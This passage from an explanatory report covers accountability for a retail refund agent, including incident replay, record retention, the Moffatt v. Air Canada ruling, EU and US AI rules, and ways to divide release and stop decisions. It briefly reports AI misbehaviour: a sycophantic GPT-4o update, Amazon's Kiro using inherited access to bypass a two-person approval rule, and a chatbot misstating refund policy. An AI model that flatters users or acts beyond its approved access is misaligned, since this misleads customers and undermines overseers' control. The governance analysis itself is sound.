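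The shop can't keep all of this itself, because the model's provider holds the training records and may delete its copy of the conversations. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the provider would store nothing. They suggest a standard retention period that a company extends when an incident needs investigation, with longer storage for riskier uses such as financial decisions. This is sensible, but they don't test whether investigators who use their framework find causes more often. They acknowledge that privacy law, storage costs and uncertainty about liability discourage companies from keeping or sharing such records.

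Even with a complete record, a replay may not reproduce the fault. If the faulty prompt produces a wrong refund in 30% of replays, five replays will all come out right 17% of the time. The team therefore has to replay the request many times against a simulated payment system, with and without the suspect sentence in the prompt.

Replaying a failed run from just before the mistake helps to reproduce the failure and find its cause. Wang, Alam and colleagues took 208 harmful runs, restored the exact context before the first harmful step, and had the same model choose that step again five times. They classed 14 runs as rare slips, in which the model repeated the harm in fewer than three of the five attempts. In 118 runs, changing one element of the context at least halved the harm, which suggested a cause. Their simulated runs were short, so a refund conversation that continues the next day may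 be harder to reproduce.

Public incident reports rarely contain the context needed to test whether the harm would recur. When GPT-5.6-sol reconstructed 11 of the incidents from their records without seeing the first reconstructions, the two sets of tests agreed for only 6 incidents on whether the harm recurred. A provider can also retire the model before the investigation ends, so the team should run its replays early.

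The new test should have two cases. In both, the order contains a broken kettle and the agent must refund $40, but only the first order has a delivery charge. The faulty version should fail the first case and pass the second. An agent that has started withholding refunds will fail both.

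## What laws and official guidance say about ownership

Before the shop can close the refund incident, someone has to decide that the repair is complete, and someone must pay any customer who lost money. A tribunal could hold the shop liable for the loss, the chief executive could hold the product owner responsible for the agent, and the on-call engineer could be the only person awake who can switch the agent off. "Ownership" can mean any of these duties or powers, and a company that has arranged for one may still lack the others.

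### Who is liable to customers

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its chatbot also concerns a refund. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement discounts. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But under the policy on a page linked in the reply, customers could not claim after travelling. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

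In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The member found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another.

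Moffatt had to prove the five elements of negligent misrepresentation: the airline owed a duty of care, its statement was misleading, it made the statement carelessly, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and Moffatt lost money as a result. A production pipeline could affect the finding on carelessness. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so it had no tests or monitoring to cite. A company with good records could argue that it had taken reasonable care, though that argument would be weak if the company knew about a fault and left the agent running.

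Records also mattered in the rest of the case. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Air Canada's contract defence failed because it never supplied the terms it relied on.

The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. It accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the full fare, but still awarded the difference between the full and reduced fares, which is roughly what the chatbot had promised. Under the same reasoning, an agent that invents a 90-day refund period could commit the shop to honoring it. An Air Canada employee had admitted a year earlier that the chatbot's words were misleading and had noted the problem so that the airline could correct it, but that did not compensate Moffatt.

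Business Law Today points out that the Moffatt v. Air Canada ruling isn't a court decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal academic Hedley (2024) called it low-level and rather superficially analysed, but expected many similar cases. The result is still a good guide to what a shop should expect, because it didn't depend on a new theory about AI. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law, which already made companies liable for their pre-programmed tools.

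Later litigation has tested whether a supplier can also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens applications for employers, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, meaning that they had delegated part of their work to it. The judge did not decide whether the claims were true. A company that only rents out a language model plays a smaller part in its customers' decisions than Workday did, so the refund shop shouldn't count on sharing its liability with the model's supplier unless their contract provides for it.

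Insurance may not cover the gap either. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025 and that standard policies leave significant gaps. The growth figure isn't very informative, because hardly anyone was using generative AI in 2021, and Gallagher Re, as a reinsurance broker, has a commercial interest in the subject. The shop can easily check the warning about policies by asking its insurer whether a wrong statement by an agent is covered.

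The shop remains liable to its customers even if it names an internal product owner for the agent, and it can't defend itself by showing that its risk function approved the release.

### Which official rules apply to an agent

Most official texts on AI either cover a narrow group of systems or are voluntary. In the European Union's AI Act, Article 26 sets out the duties of companies that use high-risk systems, and Article 73 sets out the rules for reporting serious incidents. Singapore's information and media regulator, IMDA, has a guide specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from the American standards institute NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 are general frameworks in wide use. The table compares these texts with the bank guidance that the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued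 in April.

| Text | Whom it binds | Testing | Logs | Incidents | Named responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider must show before release that the system meets the requirements | The deployer keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | The provider reports serious ones within 15 days, and some sooner | The deployer assigns oversight to competent people with authority |
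| Singapore's framework | Nobody | Accuracy, obedience to policy and tool use, before release | Actions, decisions and interactions | Ways to take a faulty agent offline | Separate duties for leaders, product teams, security teams and users |
| NIST AI RMF | Nobody | Before release and regularly afterwards | Documented tests and risks | Processes for tracking and responding to errors | Documented roles, with executives responsible for decisions about risk |
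| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it, often to gain a certificate | Planned verification and validation | Event logs, where the organisation decides it needs them | A plan for informing users | Roles that top management assigns |
| US bank guidance | Nobody, and it excludes agentic AI | Validation, generally before first use | An inventory and documentation of models | Procedures for problems that monitoring finds | Individuals responsible for each key activity |

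The refund agent is probably not a high-risk system under the AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits, but not shop refunds. Lighter duties apply if the shop serves European customers. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, notes that the transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Under these rules, customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The shop must also take measures to help its staff understand AI, though the law sets no level that each person must reach. Data-protection law also applies, and Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that regulators in France, Britain and Spain have published their views on agents.

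### If the shop's agent were high-risk

If the shop let customers pay in instalments and used a second agent to decide who gets credit, it would have much more to do, because assessing people's creditworthiness is on the high-risk list.

A shop that builds its own credit agent on a rented model would probably have the duties of both a provider and a deployer. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that a provider is whoever develops a high-risk system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses the system in its work. The model's supplier has separate duties.

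As a deployer, the shop would have to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. An employee who can watch the agent but has to ask someone else to stop it may not have enough authority. The shop would also have to monitor the agent, tell applicants that it uses one, and suspend the agent if it had reason to think that normal use posed a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It would have to keep logs for six months, and IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that medium-sized companies often can't prove that anyone knows how to retrieve their logs. The shop could check this by asking an employee to produce the full record of one five-month-old credit decision.

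If the shop's credit agent has been turning down women more often than equally reliable men, and this breaches laws protecting fundamental rights, it is a serious incident. As provider, the shop would have to report it as soon as it had established a likely causal link, and within 15 days of learning about the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete, which is sensible because finding the cause of an agent's failure may take weeks. The 15 days can start before the product owner hears about the problem, so much of that time could pass while a complaint sits unread in a support queue.

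Article 73 also requires the provider to tell the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who tests new prompts on the live agent to see which one removes the bias could break this rule. Replaying applications on a separate copy of the faulty version should be safe. Because the rule covers investigations, it doesn't seem to prevent a rollback that stops the harm, as long as the team keeps the faulty manifest and everything it lists.

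A company that deploys an agent bought from someone else must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, and then the authorities. The European Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), almost two months after the legal deadline for finished guidance. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that the provider's reporting duties pass to the deployer if the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours. A deployer should therefore have a draft report ready to send.

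The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't mention Article 73, which is in a different chapter, but it does cover the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so Article 73 seems to have little to apply to before then.

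The new dates come with an exemption that will be hard to apply to agents. If a private company's system is already in service when the rules start to apply, the rules cover it only if its design later changes significantly. A team that edits its agent every week will need to know which edits are significant, and dated manifests would let it show what changed and when.

The European Union also rewrote the rule on suppliers, and breaking it can now lead to a fine. The provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. This gives the shop a legal basis for asking its model supplier about known faults and planned changes. The rule doesn't cover the refund agent, so the shop can rely only on its bargaining power there.

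### Why the American frontier laws don't cover the refund agent

California's SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires them within 72 hours. Neither deadline applies to the refund incident, because both laws regulate companies that develop the most powerful models, and the shop, whatever its size, only rents one. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's law also applies to developers above that revenue, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

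The kinds of incident also differ. SB 53 covers events such as a developer losing control of a model in a way that kills or injures someone, which is far more serious than issuing three hundred refunds that are $6 too high.

The laws could still affect the shop indirectly, because its model supplier may have to report a dangerous fault. Latham & Watkins describe a similar duty in Europe for makers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. These reports go to public authorities, so a shop that wants to be told at the same time should ask for that in its contract with the supplier.

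### What the voluntary frameworks add

Singapore's framework comes closest to describing the refund agent's situation. The digital ministry's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents the framework as guidance, and Conventus Law classes it as non-binding. IMDA updated the framework in May after comments from more than 60 companies.

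One of its case studies shows how the accounting firm PwC divides responsibility for an agent that drafts reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the business needs the agent, answers for its responsible use and makes sure people oversee it. A technology risk team helps assess the dangers and advises on controls. The department that built the agent maintains it and watches for changes in the model. Because the risk team's role is advisory, the owner seems free to disagree with it.

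IMDA also recommends giving every agent a unique identity tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. That isn't specific enough for the refund agent, because naming a department doesn't establish whom to call at three in the morning, and a supervising agent also needs an owner.

Another case study comes from Dayos, which sells agents and uses one for its own IT support. The company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and never handles the remaining 10%, which include changes to live systems. A designated reviewer audits a sample of the automated work every two weeks. The method would suit the refund shop, but Dayos seems too generous in classifying requests for system access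 as fully reversible, because people can still remember what they read after their access is withdrawn.

The NIST and ISO texts are more general. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) observes that both set objectives for an organisation without prescribing how to control an agent while it runs. Under NIST's 2023 framework, though, organisations should assign responsibility for deactivating a system that performs outside its intended use. ISACA's survey suggests that many companies haven't done this. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a system for managing AI, but not that a particular agent making payments sends them to the right people.

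Cheng and colleagues propose a framework to fill this gap and illustrate it with a customer-service email agent, though they state that this example isn't an empirical evaluation. In the example, the person who starts the agent's job also approves the email it writes. That person knows what the email should contain but is badly placed to notice if the job itself was a mistake.

### Three lines of defence

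Banks have long separated the people who take a risk from those who check it, commonly through three lines of defence. The first line is the business team, which runs the product and manages its risks. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who set limits and challenge the business team's decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. At the refund shop, the product owner and engineers would be the first line and the risk function the second. An auditor, as the third line, might check once a year whether the risk function had ever sent a release back.

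The American guidance of April 2026 is less strict about structure than this model suggests. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on how a bank organises its risk function. They also warn about conflicts of interest between a model's developers and its validators. A small company could reasonably conclude that it needs an independent reviewer but not necessarily a separate department.

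The guidance also lets a bank use a model before validating it when the business need is urgent, if the bank gives more attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on use. A canary release with a low payment cap would be a similar compromise for an agent.

Banks have no duty to follow this guidance. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or broken laws. For agents, a bank has only its general risk-management practices to guide it. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. American Banker complains that bankers have to work out the details themselves until the agencies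 issue something more specific.

### Dividing responsibility for the refund agent

None of these texts specifies who at the shop should approve a new prompt. The table below shows one way to divide the work, based on the principles above and the incident procedure described earlier. "Decides" marks the team with the final say.

| Decision | Product | Engineering | Risk | Legal | Model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
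| Test approval | Defines a correct refund | Writes and runs the tests | Decides whether the suite covers the serious risks | Checks the policy against consumer law | Discloses known weaknesses of the model |
| Release | Decides on ordinary changes | Confirms that the manifest is complete and rollback works | Can block changes that give the agent new powers | Reviews new promises to customers | Gives notice before changing or retiring the model |
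| Accepted risk | Proposes a limit, such as ten wrong payments a day, and answers for keeping to it | Estimates how often the agent will fail | Decides whether the limit is acceptable | Identifies risks that the law doesn't let the shop take | Explains how reliable the service is |
| Monitoring | Reviews complaints and wrong payments every week | Decides on alarms and responds to them | Checks its own sample of refunds | Decides how long to keep personal data | Reports faults in its service |
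| Emergency stop | Decides on a full shutdown, except in an emergency | Decides on limited stops, and on a full one if the danger is severe | Can demand a stop | Can demand a stop | Provides an emergency contact |
| Customer redress | Decides whom to repay and how | Finds the affected customers | Checks that the list is complete | Advises on what the law requires and handles claims | Supplies its records, and pays if the contract requires it |
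| Closure of incidents | Presents the cause and the repairs | Adds the test cases | Decides | Confirms that the necessary notices have gone out | Explains any fault in the model |

Each "decides" should have a named person beside it, and a deputy to cover holidays. In a small shop, the finance manager could do the risk work, because finance staff understand refunds and don't report to the product owner. Jönsson and colleagues drew on workshops and interviews with companies and public agencies for their framework, which also gives business owners and legal officers operational duties alongside the engineers. That suits the refund agent, because its worst fault came from a misunderstanding of policy that an engineer alone might not have noticed.

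The model supplier makes none of the decisions in the table and doesn't answer to the shop's customers, yet it can stop the agent by suspending the shop's account, or change the agent's behaviour by updating the model. The shop can reduce this danger by arranging a fallback, such as sending requests to staff. IMDA recommends settling obligations such as security, performance guarantees and data protection in contracts with outside parties, and reconsidering whether the agent is worth the risk if the supplier won't agree to them. A large supplier is unlikely to negotiate with a small customer, so reconsidering may be the customer's only real option.

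If engineering and the product owner disagree about a stop during an incident, the agent should stay stopped until they settle it. Stopping the refund agent by mistake makes customers wait somewhat longer, and staff can reverse the stop.

### One owner, shared ownership or an independent veto

In the simplest design, one product owner makes every decision. The owner knows the refund policy, hears the complaints, and can approve a correction to dangerous wording such as "in full" within minutes, without having to explain the problem to a committee. The owner also can't blame anyone else when something goes wrong.

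The same person usually has targets for cost and customer satisfaction, and the faulty prompt improved satisfaction on the day it was live. An owner who wants to believe a release is good may not look hard for evidence against it. This can happen without bad faith, as when Anthropic was slow to reverse Claude Code's lower default effort. An outsider might have asked sooner whether users were happy with the change.

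With shared ownership, product, engineering, risk and legal staff all have to agree. Each team may notice a problem that the others miss. But each may also assume that another has checked the agent's payment cap, and an engineer who needs to stop the agent at midnight may not know whose permission to get. Many teams can contribute, but the final decision works better when one named person makes it.

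An independent veto lets someone outside the product team block a release. The case for it is that advice is easy to ignore. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts, and testers with a veto might have stopped it. The Federal Reserve's idea of effective challenge includes having enough standing and influence to bring about change, and a veto is the clearest way to provide that.

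A veto can also do harm. If the risk function has to approve every change and takes two days, 600 wrong payments will go out before the faulty prompt is corrected. The risk function should therefore never be able to block a rollback or an emergency stop. A reviewer who doesn't understand agents may also approve everything or block everything. To guard against complacency in people who approve agents' actions, IMDA suggests monitoring how often they overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. The shop could apply the same check to its risk reviewer, because someone who approves 100 releases in a row, at two minutes each, isn't challenging them much.

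In this rough example, a veto would cost the shop more than it saves. Suppose the shop makes 50 releases a year, five of them as faulty as the delivery-charge prompt. A reviewer who catches 40% of bad releases and blocks 10% of good ones would stop two bad releases and delay four or five good ones. If each bad release costs $1,800, the review saves $3,600 a year. At half a day per release, it also takes 25 working days, which cost more than the savings.

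If one of those releases raised the payment cap from $100 to $1,000, three hundred wrong payments could cost up to $300,000, and half a day of review would be worthwhile. The responsibility table therefore lets the risk function veto only changes that give the agent new powers, and leaves ordinary prompt edits to the product owner. The weakness is that somebody has to decide which changes are ordinary, and a harmful change can look ordinary, as the words "in full" did. The payment tool also needs automatic limits to stop wrong payments caused by changes the reviewer never sees.

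Good evidence on these designs is lacking. The frameworks recommend clear roles but don't show that companies with clear roles have fewer incidents. The post-mortems support different conclusions. The GPT-4o incident suggests that testers need more power. The caching bug in Claude Code had already passed human and automated reviews, so another reviewer with a veto might well have approved it too. At Amazon, Kiro inherited access that let it bypass the two-person approval rule.

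A company could learn from its own decisions by having the risk reviewer record a verdict on every release before the canary starts. Blocked releases would normally provide no evidence, since nobody sees how they would have behaved, but the company could put them through shadow running, where they can't pay anyone, and check whether the objection was right. Progress would be slow because a single company would have few faulty releases to learn from. If there are five a year, a reviewer who catches two one year and four the next may only have been luckier. Companies would therefore have to pool their records to find out whether a veto prevents enough harm to justify the delays.
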